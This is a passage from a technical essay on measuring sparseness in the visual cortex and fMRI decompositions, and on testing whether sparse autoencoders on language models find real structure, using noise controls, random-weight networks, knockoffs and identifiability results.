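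The index therefore depends on the stimuli as well as the cells. In the monkey data, the highest and lowest scores both came from the lateral intraparietal cortex, which scored 0.98 for eight shapes and 0.59 for eight locations. The anterior inferotemporal cortex showed the opposite pattern, with 0.82 for shapes and 0.94 for locations. This makes sense if the first area mainly distinguishes locations and the second mainly distinguishes shapes. A benchmark of 0 also seems too strict, because it would require all cells to have roughly the same average response, and neurons fire very unequally whichever instrument is used to measure them.

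The recordings have weaknesses, but these don't explain the result. All the V1 and V2 data came from anaesthetised monkeys, but the index was just as high in the other areas, where the monkeys were awake. Some multielectrode channels picked up small clusters of cells, which could inflate the index because a channel that pools three cells will tend to record more spikes than one that isolates a single cell, whatever the stimulus. But a separate V1 data set of individually sorted cells gave 0.74. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Lehky and colleagues.

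The same check works on a sparse autoencoder. Suppose an SAE with 25,000 latents has 32 active on every token, but 24 of them are always the same. L0 is 32, as it would be if all 32 changed from token to token. If the latents are either on or off, the pseudosparseness index is about 0.75, and only eight latents per token distinguish one token from another.

### Ten cells or sixty-six

A sparseness score also depends on how many cells the experimenter recorded. For gratings, the median kurtosis was 2.24 in a recording of 66 V1 cells, though it varied widely from one grating to the next. It was −0.72 in groups of ten cells, which Lehky and colleagues assembled by taking one cell from each of ten recording sessions. When they instead drew random groups of ten from the 66 cells, the scores closely matched those of the assembled groups, so the gap was caused by the number of cells and not by combining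 cells from separate sessions. The pseudosparseness index was much less sensitive to the number of cells.

The gap comes from the formula for kurtosis. The maximum score, reached when one cell responds and the rest are silent, is 4.3 for ten cells and 60 for 66 cells. The score of a Gaussian sample also depends on its size, averaging about −0.8 for ten values and approaching 0 for large samples. A score of −0.72 from ten cells therefore does not indicate a code denser than Gaussian. Comparisons between two brain areas, or between two network layers of different widths, need the same number of units from each.

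Researchers also often divide each neuron's responses by its average response, or subtract that average, before comparing cells. Lehky and colleagues warn that this brings the pseudosparseness index artificially close to zero. Subtraction guarantees this, because once every cell averages zero over the stimuli, the population responses to all the stimuli add up to zero and can't, on average, correlate strongly and positively with one another. An index near zero after this step is not evidence of a sparse code, since almost any data would produce it.

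Whether raw or rescaled responses describe the code better depends on how the receiving neurons process them. If those neurons adapt to each input's usual level, only departures from that level matter to them, so rescaled responses are better. Raw responses are better if the neurons simply add up spikes. We can't tell from the recordings which is the case, so it is sensible to report the score both ways. Tang and colleagues measured each cell in monkey V1 against its own maximum. Their figure of about 0.5% therefore isn't dominated by a minority of very active cells, but it also doesn't reflect how unevenly the cells fire.

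### Ferrets growing up, rats going under

Even without a cut-off for sparseness, researchers can compare a brain's sparseness under different conditions. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) did this in two ways in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, to find out whether the cortex actively makes its code sparser or whether the high scores in earlier studies were a by-product of something else.

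The researchers first compared ferrets of different ages, which produced the result that seemed to refute sparse coding. They expected sparseness to rise with age because all three of their measures rose in a standard sparse coding model as it learned from small patches of natural images. They then recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a film. All three measures fell with age, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.79, and the recorded signals became more dependent on one another.

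Each electrode typically picked up several cells, and Berkes and colleagues set the threshold for counting a spike by hand. Pooling cells lowers the sparseness score, but they argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between ages. Their argument holds only if an electrode picks up about as many cells in young ferrets as in adults.

The more serious objection is that the prediction was wrong. In Zylberberg and DeWeese's simulations, whether sparseness rose or fell during training depended on the starting point. This was true even when they used Olshausen and Field's original code and changed only the size of the random patterns with which training began. If the starting patterns are faint, the network needs large activities to rebuild an image. The penalty on activity then switches off many units, so the representation starts out very sparse and becomes less sparse as the patterns grow stronger.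 The ferret data don't support sparse coding either, since the theory is equally compatible with a rise or a fall in sparseness.

The argument about starting points doesn't apply to the second comparison, between waking and anaesthesia. In a sparse coding network, many combinations of active units can usually account for the same input. Berkes and colleagues give the example of two units whose activities, x₁ and x₂, must satisfy x₁ + 1.3x₂ = 2, apart from noise. Infinitely many pairs do so, but only two leave one unit silent (x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1.54). The units must compete through the connections between them to reach one of these two solutions. When the researchers weakened those connections in the model, sparseness fell.

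Low doses of the anaesthetic isoflurane seem to weaken connections within the cortex while leaving most of the input from the eyes intact, so sparseness should fall under anaesthesia. But in three rats watching a film shot by someone walking through a wood, all three measures of sparseness rose. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the difference between waking and anaesthetised V1 may pose a further challenge to sparse coding models.

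But the rise could simply reflect the lower overall firing rate under anaesthesia. The researchers computed their scores from 25-millisecond windows with only 5 to 11 recorded units at a time, and for population sparseness they had to discard windows without any spikes. As spikes become rarer, more of the remaining windows contain activity from just one unit, and such a window gets the maximum Treves-Rolls score of 1 however the cortex encodes images. Lifetime sparseness has the same weakness. Berkes and colleagues note that the Treves-Rolls score doesn't change if all firing rates drop by the same factor, but this doesn't hold for spike counts that are mostly 0 or 1. One could test this explanation by randomly deleting spikes from the waking recordings until both conditions have equally many.

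Most earlier studies that reported high sparseness in V1 used anaesthetised animals, so their figures are probably too high.

Changing the stimulus instead of the animal's state gives better evidence that the cortex makes its responses sparser. A V1 cell responds to things in one small part of the visual field. Sachdev and colleagues describe an experiment by Vinje and Gallant in which cells responded more sparsely when natural stimuli also covered the area around that part. Zylberberg and colleagues add that cells become less correlated with one another when the stimulus covers a larger area, and they attribute both effects to inhibitory connections. Sachdev and colleagues consider the mechanism unsettled. One study that recorded inside cells found increased inhibition, while another found that excitation and inhibition both decreased. Here too, higher sparseness often comes with fewer spikes,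 so the comparison would be more convincing if spike counts were equal.

### Deriving the visual cortex from an objective

The best-known argument for sparse coding rests on Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm, not on a measured sparseness score. The algorithm described small patches of natural images as weighted sums of patterns, which started as random noise. For each batch of patches, it found the weights, or activities, that best balanced accuracy against total activity, then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After many rounds, the patterns became short striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and stripe width.

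The patterns the algorithm learned look much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, meaning the arrangements of light and dark that make those cells fire, even though nobody programmed the algorithm to look for edges. This shows that a preference for low activity, together with the statistics of natural images, is enough to produce such patterns. It doesn't show that the preference is necessary, or that the brain has it.

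The match wasn't perfect. Zylberberg and colleagues report that a later model, which limits the number of active units instead of their total activity, learned the full range of shapes in V1, including small round spots and long edge detectors. Both models also had a biological problem, because each connection needed information about many distant cells to learn. They therefore built a network of 1,536 spiking units in which each connection uses only the activity of the two cells it joins. It too learned the full range of shapes, and it represented an average patch of 256 pixels with just 75 spikes. But its activity is low because each unit adjusts its threshold to reach an average firing rate that the researchers chose, much as one chooses k in a TopK sparse autoencoder.

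Other objectives lead to similar patterns. Bell and Sejnowski's 1997 algorithm looks for statistically independent components instead of sparse ones, and it also finds edge filters in natural scenes. Another approach has no explicit goal of sparseness and strengthens or weakens connections according to the relative timing of spikes. *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity* (2021) compares a model of this kind with sparse coding and independent components. The sparseness of the timing model's population response varied widely from image to image, while the other two models used roughly the same number of units for each image. Researchers could look for this difference in the cortex, which makes it more useful than another demonstration that a model learns edge filters. The comparison isn't quite even, because the timing model's sparseness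 was measured on its units' internal voltage and not on their spikes.

High kurtosis in the cortex doesn't show that the cortex is optimized for sparseness either. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) filtered 55 natural scenes and found that kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. This fits the idea that evolution favoured sparse codes. But most of a natural scene is smooth, with occasional edges, so a cell that detects edges will respond weakly most of the time and strongly now and then. If the cortex came to detect edges for some other reason, the kurtosis would be just as high. Berkes and colleagues prefer an explanation of this sort, in which sparseness is largely a side effect of neurons' selectivity.

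Rival theories also have gaps. Berkes and others proposed that V1 learns what to expect of the visual world, which would explain why its activity becomes more correlated with age. According to Zylberberg and DeWeese, theories of this type had not explained the shapes of simple cells' receptive fields as of 2013, although sparse coding had.

Latents that people recognise, such as Arabic script, are good evidence that an SAE has picked up something in the data, but they don't establish that the network is built the way the method assumes. Arguments for SAEs often rely on that inference, as does the argument from receptive fields. To favour a sparse description over its rivals, we need a prediction on which they disagree.

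### What does independent component analysis select for?

Brain imaging researchers also disputed what a decomposition method really finds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats a scan as a sum of fixed maps whose strengths vary over time. It looks for maps that are statistically independent, so that one map's value at a voxel gives no information about another map's value there.

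Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that the two most popular ICA algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work because the brain maps are sparse, not because the algorithms select for independence. In a sparse map, only a small part of the brain is active.

They tested this on artificial maps of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of two maps had one active rectangle on an inactive background, and the algorithms had to separate mixtures of the two maps. Two such maps are independent if their rectangles overlap exactly as much as chance would predict. For rectangles covering 15% and 20% of the grid, that overlap is 3% of the grid. In one version, both algorithms failed even though the maps were independent. When they moved one rectangle so that the two no longer touched, the maps became dependent and both algorithms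 succeeded. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, the algorithms succeeded wherever the rectangles were.

Daubechies and colleagues also scanned three people who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges. Choosing the overlap that made the wedges independent helped little, if at all. Analysing the whole brain instead of only the region that responded to the checkerboard usually helped. The researchers attributed this to sparsity, because the active region was then a smaller share of the whole.

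Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) objected in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that changing the size of a rectangle changes the shape of the distribution of pixel values as well as the sparsity. The standard setting of Infomax suits distributions with a single peak and heavy tails. The medium and large rectangles produced distributions with two peaks and near-Gaussian kurtosis, which is about the worst case for both algorithms.

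To isolate this effect, Calhoun and colleagues generated sources that were always independent and varied only the size of the active area. They added a very large active area, which gave the highest kurtosis. They also tested Infomax with a second setting, suited to light-tailed distributions, and a more flexible algorithm called ICA-EBM. The table shows the kurtosis of one of the two sources and the separation error of each method. An error of 0 is perfect, and they consider anything below 0.1 good.

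| Active area | Kurtosis | Infomax, heavy-tailed setting | Infomax, light-tailed setting | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Standard Infomax did best with the very large active area. If sparsity means that little of the map is active, this is the least sparse of the four cases, and the result contradicts the claim that Infomax selects for sparsity. But if sparsity means high kurtosis, as it does for Field and for Lehky and colleagues, this case is the sparsest. A map that is active nearly everywhere has high kurtosis because its few inactive pixels stand out, just as a few active pixels do in a mostly inactive map. Calhoun and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

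Their title overstates the case too, because standard Infomax failed on the medium and large areas even though the sources were independent. The table better supports a more modest claim, that each algorithm succeeds when the sources have the kind of distribution it was designed for. The checkerboard analysis, which Calhoun and colleagues didn't repeat, has the same flaw, since adding inactive parts of the brain changes the distribution of values as well as the share that is active. Their view of ICA is still the usual one, and *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* (2026), for example, describes the method as maximising independence.

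A sparse autoencoder is also biased toward few active latents with nonnegative values. Before crediting its success to the network, one should test it on artificial data with known components, varying their number, overlap and distribution one at a time. Some of the data should have components that aren't sparse, to show what the autoencoder returns when its assumption is false. Trying a method with a different bias on the same activations also helps.

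L0 depends on which state of a property the SAE represents as zero. Suppose a property is present on 95% of tokens. A latent that marks its presence adds 0.95 to L0. If the SAE's fixed offset already includes the property, a latent that marks its absence carries the same information and adds only 0.05.

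## Can a sparse autoencoder find sparsity where the network has learned none?

A researcher sets the L0 of a TopK sparse autoencoder, so only the accuracy of its reconstructions can be evidence about the network. But even data with no structure can be reconstructed fairly well. Among 768 independent draws from a normal distribution, the 32 farthest from zero are about 4% of the values, yet on average they account for about 25% of the variance. The 10% farthest from zero account for 44%. A dictionary with two entries per axis, one for each direction, could keep exactly those 32 values and set the rest to zero, and a larger dictionary could reconstruct the draws more accurately.

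An explained variance of 25% at an L0 of 32 would therefore be no evidence of sparsity in the network, and it's hard to judge by intuition whether 60% or 80% would be. It is more useful to compare the explained variance for the network's activations with that for a null model, using the same dictionary size and L0 for both. What a difference shows depends on which properties of the activations the null model lacks.

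### Language models against noise

Deng and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, using Gaussian noise as the main null model. They didn't train an SAE. Their program alternated between improving a dictionary and choosing the coefficients for each activation, one entry at a time, starting with the direction that matched best. They then scored the result with a measure they called the normalised loss:

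(||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁) / (λ × largest coefficient),

with each part averaged over the data. If the reconstruction is perfect, the squared error disappears and the score is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one, which is roughly a count of active features weighted by strength. If the reconstruction is poor, the remaining error raises the score, so a dictionary can't look sparse just by leaving things out.

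The first test of the score used artificial activations with 256 dimensions, made from 1,024 random feature directions. The score tracked the true level of sparsity up to a value of about 20 and then flattened out. It also distinguished sparse data from three controls: Gaussian data, data with every coordinate set at random to one of two opposite values, and Gaussian points rescaled to very different lengths. In the third control, each unit is small most of the time and occasionally very large, although no sparse dictionary underlies the data. A plain count of non-zero coefficients mistook this control for sparse data.

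The real data came from small language models. Token embeddings from three families (BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2/GPT-Neo) scored far below Gaussian noise. The later layers of four BERT models, run on sentences from Wikipedia, did too. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again. The dictionaries reproduced over 90% of the variance in the embeddings and at least 98% in the BERT layers, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the low scores.

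Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weaker if the true features far outnumber the dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. Each activation combines directions from such a large set that hardly any direction recurs often enough to stand out. The score still worked with 2,048 features in 256 dimensions, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a model that looked no sparser than noise could still have sparse features.

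A clear gap between the real activations and the Gaussian control is also ambiguous, because the control spread its variance equally over all directions and real activations don't. If 90% of the variance in some 768-dimensional data lies along 40 directions, 40 active entries are enough to rebuild that 90% even if the data are otherwise pure noise. Principal component analysis could exploit the same unevenness without any sparsity. A stricter control would be Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. Deng and colleagues centred the embeddings but compared them with standard Gaussian noise. Their result is good evidence that a few active entries describe a language model's activations better than they describe featureless noise, but it is less clear how much of that advantage is due to sparsity.

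### A network with random weights

A noise baseline can't show whether the structure in the activations came from training or from the text. Separating the two requires a null model that is itself a network.

In a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study AI models should likewise run their entire analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. For a language model, the natural choice is the same architecture with random weights.

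Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the title of the January 2026 revision makes a narrower and more defensible claim. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size the researchers compared the trained model with three random ones:

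- the model as it stood at step 0, before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn from a Gaussian that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- a model redrawn in the same way except for its embeddings, which kept their trained values.

A fourth comparison, the noise control, kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise each time it occurred. The word "cat" has a different vector at each appearance, so a latent should have nothing to detect.

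They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32, each with 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. A large language model wrote a description of each sampled latent from examples of text on which the latent was active. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the latent was active on those tokens. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

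In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that bigger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. Another of their results doesn't fit easily with this explanation. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with k = 4 and a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations scored about as well as the full-sized ones, though it reconstructed the activations much less accurately. The score can evidently stay high while an SAE gets worse by other measures.

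Models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, probably because their weights had the same overall size as the trained ones. A researcher who used only step 0 would find a somewhat larger difference and might attribute all of it to training, when part of it came from the scale of the weights.

### What the random latents respond to

The latents from random networks were easy to describe mostly because they were simple. Many were active on just one token. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent at layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about coaches, medical practice equipment or running shoes. In a model with redrawn weights, another was active on the fragment "lat" in "latimes.com", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", which have no concept in common. In a trained model, one latent at layer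 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, which is somewhat closer to representing a topic.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. For each latent, they took the examples on which it was most active and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

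In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because a latent that responds at random also spreads over many tokens, and the noise control had high entropy everywhere. High entropy is more informative when the latent also has a good auto-interpretability score, which means that one description covers many different words. Some latents from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both. In the random versions, the more tokens a latent covered, the worse its description predicted its activations.

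This is the clearest difference between trained and random networks in the study, and the average scores didn't show it. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has discovered learned computation, as many people had inferred. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

### Does a random layer preserve sparsity or create it?

Why should a network that has learned nothing yield tidy latents at all? One explanation is that the input is already sparse and random layers leave it that way. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero. A layer that multiplies x by a weight matrix W gives

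Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

W moves every direction in the dictionary but leaves the list z unchanged, so the same few entries are active. An SAE trained on the output can recover z about as well as before, whether or not W was learned, provided W doesn't map different directions to nearly the same one.

The argument is especially strong for language. Each input token is one item from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it can be written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the sparsest possible code. The embedding table then serves as D. This holds even when the embeddings are random, as long as each token has its own vector. It would explain why so many latents in random networks represent single tokens.

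Real layers also apply non-linear functions, which the equation leaves out. Heap and colleagues studied this case using 10,000 artificial points made from three features in two dimensions. The features were usually small and occasionally very large, so the points formed three arms, one for each feature. After the points went through a small random network with a ReLU step, the three arms were still visible and fewer points lay between them, so the network appeared to have made the structure sharper.

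That observation led to the second explanation, that random layers create sparsity or add to it. To test this, the researchers generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, along with a Gaussian control with the same mean and variance. SAEs needed far less latent activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the Gaussian noise. But when the researchers passed both through a random two-layer network and trained new SAEs on the outputs, the two were almost equally easy to reconstruct, so the random network had made the noise look much like sparse data.

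They repeated this with GloVe vectors, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it in text. These vectors were easier to describe sparsely than matching noise, but the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. Both the vectors and the noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

Some of this apparent sparsity may only reflect uneven variance. A random network stretches data more in some directions than in others, and an SAE, like any compression method, does better when a few directions hold most of the variance. Comparing the outputs with Gaussian noise of the same covariance would show how much of the apparent sparsity this unevenness doesn't explain. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that random networks create sparsity.

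Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in full-sized random transformers. The noise control supports preservation, at least for the latents that people can interpret. It has all the layers of a language model but no stable link between words and vectors, and its latents were nearly impossible to describe. Its reconstruction errors also tended to grow from layer to layer, whereas one would expect them to shrink if each layer added sparsity. But the control's layers were trained, so it doesn't directly test what random layers do to noise.

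### Why chess gave the opposite answer

Two earlier experiments had found a clear difference between trained and random networks. In one, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer language model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Auto-interpretability scores were clearly lower for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored lower than the trained versions.

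The other experiment, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used SAEs trained on two small transformers. One transformer had been trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games, and both were given only lists of moves, never the board. Facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3, can be checked, so the researchers could test whether the latents matched them.

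The study used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage measures how well the best single latent for each fact about a piece on a square detects that fact. Each of these latents gets a rating from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses, and coverage is the average rating. Board reconstruction measures how well the boards of new games can be filled in using only latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact.

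| Best result | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The random networks' coverage scores are less impressive than they look, because a latent that is always active scores 0.33 for any fact that is true a fifth of the time, even though it detects nothing. Such a latent doesn't raise the board reconstruction score, which was close to zero for the random networks.

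Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare, and its rarity is related to its meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so a random network has less meaningful sparsity to pass along from its input.

The difference in data may be part of the explanation, but the metrics differ just as much. An auto-interpretability score measures whether some description fits a latent, and "active on the word trainers" fits perfectly. The chess scores test for particular facts that no single move contains. To determine whether a knight is on f3, a network has to combine the move that put it there with every later move that might have removed it. A random network can pass along information about the last move, but it hasn't learned to track a game.

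If the metric is what matters, trained and random networks should also score differently on language data when the metric tests for specific facts. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes such a comparison for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from the untrained (step-0) model at isolating known properties of a text, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes, but their auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher. Both tests used the same kind of data and differed only in what they measured, which supports the view that the metric matters.

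Classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so part of the advantage of the trained model's SAEs reflects the information available to them. A network that has learned nothing still keeps enough information about its input for a classifier to sort texts by topic and language quite well, because different topics and languages use different words. One test favoured the random model, but it measures how far accuracy falls when the experimenter removes the relevant latents, and *SAEBench* warns that such changes aren't comparable between models that start from different accuracies.

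### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Comparing a trained network with a random one guards against crediting training with structure that was already there, but not against coincidence. Someone who searches 30,000 latents for signs of sentiment will find some that correlate with positive reviews by chance, which is the same problem the salmon study illustrated.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a remedy from statistics called knockoffs. For every latent, a program generates an artificial partner. The partners have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the program makes them without looking at the labels, so they contain no extra information about whether a review is positive. A classifier then receives both sets and learns a weight for each member. The statistic for latent j is

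Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its partner, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10%, one chooses the lowest threshold t for which

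(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an SAE on the smallest Pythia model. At a threshold of 0.158, 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 can have fallen below −0.158.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false discoveries but not missed ones. A latent can fail because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information. The limit on false discoveries also depends on the knockoffs behaving like the original latents. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian model, but latents that are zero much of the time aren't Gaussian. If the knockoffs behave differently from the originals, W need not be symmetric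 for uninformative latents, and the 10% limit on false discoveries is only approximate. Testing the procedure on artificial labels with a known relation to the latents would show how far off the limit is.

Even a perfect knockoff test would not solve the random-network problem, because it tests whether a latent helps to predict a label, and the label is a property of the text. An SAE on a random network could easily have a latent for the word "terrible", and that latent would correctly pass the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that correcting for many tests removes the easy false positives but leaves the hard ones, which are large compared with chance but no larger than what a random network produces.

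### Matching the control to the claim

Each of these controls removes something different. People can mean four things when they call a network's sparsity real, and three of the controls can each test one of those meanings.

| Control | What it removes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for every token | The stable link between a word and its vector | The structure comes from the input data |
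| Gaussian noise with the activations' own covariance | All structure beyond the mean and covariance | The activations have sparse statistics |
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | Training made the activations sparse |
| Knockoff latents | Any extra information about the label | None of the four, but it limits chance findings about a task |

No control in the table tests whether the network uses the sparse parts in its computation. Testing that requires an intervention. The usual check replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. A random network is of little help as a control here, because it predicts text so badly that it has little accuracy to lose.

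Less drastic controls can narrow down the third claim. One can give random weights to a single block of layers to see what that block contributes, or randomise part of the SAE and leave the network unchanged, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. One can also compare checkpoints saved during training, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did by training one shared dictionary on several checkpoints of a Pythia model. Early latents often detected particular tokens, and detectors for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger later, which agrees with the rise in token entropy. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features that were present after 1,000 training steps in two Pythia models and persisted. Of these, 35% in one model and 31% in the other were already weakly active at random initialisation. Training seems to have strengthened some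 existing structure and added a good deal of new structure.

A single random network also can't show how much random networks differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends analysing several and counting how many do at least as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so it takes at least 20 to get below 0.05. Such a test is necessary for the slight difference in auto-interpretability that *SAEBench* found, but hardly for a gap as large as the one in chess (0.01 against 0.85).

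## If a sparse description fits, is it the right one and the only one?

Even if a trained network's activations pass every control and a sparse dictionary fits them much better than it fits noise, a different dictionary might fit them equally well. The labels on the first dictionary's latents would then partly reflect the random weights its training started from. Statisticians call a dictionary identifiable if the data admit no other, apart from changes in the order of its entries and the scale of its directions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) defines this for a whole data set. If one description uses at most k entries for every point, any other description that does so must be the same, apart from those changes.

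### Two dictionaries for the same points

Take two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rival dictionary with the directions (3, −1) and (−1, 3) can reproduce the same points:

| Point | Strengths along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Strengths along (3, −1) and (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| (5, 1) | 5 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (1, 5) | 1 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| (8, 0) | 8 and 0 | 3 and 1 |

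If the two features always occur together, as in the first three points, both dictionaries describe each point exactly with two entries, so there is no reason to prefer either. The data determine the plane that contains the two directions, but not the directions themselves. The last point, where the first feature occurs alone, favours the original dictionary, because only that dictionary describes it with a single entry.

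Identifiability therefore depends on varied data and on codes that are sparse enough for the dictionary's directions. Suppose two different lists of coefficients, z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, where D is the dictionary, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. This can't happen if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) writes the condition as k < spark(D)/2, where the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions.

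In a space of 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, which would allow up to 384 active entries. An SAE with an L0 of 64 is far below that limit. But the condition assumes exact reconstruction, and SAEs always leave some error. Directions that are nearly dependent then cause almost as much trouble as dependent ones. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore use a stricter condition from signal processing, called restricted isometry:

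(1 − δ)||z||² ≤ ||Dz||² ≤ (1 + δ)||z||²

for every sparse z, with a small δ. Any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular, so that clearly different codes produce clearly different activations. Nobody can check every possible group in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only groups that occur in the data. They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different entries.

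Language models probably do not meet these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes strongly overlapping directions as probably unavoidable in their activations. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability even when the number of features is unknown, but it assumes that different features rarely occur together and have well-separated directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE can recover all the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never has more than one feature, far fewer than an L0 of 64 implies.

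A unique sparse description can require much less data than the worst case suggests. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* guarantees uniqueness with k × C(m, k)² suitably chosen points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of m directions are active. That is 4,050 points for ten directions with two active, but about 10¹⁰⁴ for 3,200 directions with 20 active. For random data and dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* cites results in which the number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of directions.

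### A test with known features

Even if only one dictionary fits, an SAE may fail to find it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then set the SAEs' dictionary size to 3,200 and L0 to 20 to match the data. No one knows the corresponding values for a real model.

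When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last trains nested dictionaries of several sizes) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if a latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The three SAEs that recovered almost no features still explained about 67% of the variance.

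In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct a good deal without finding the rest. A researcher looking only at explained variance would have had no reason to prefer TopK.

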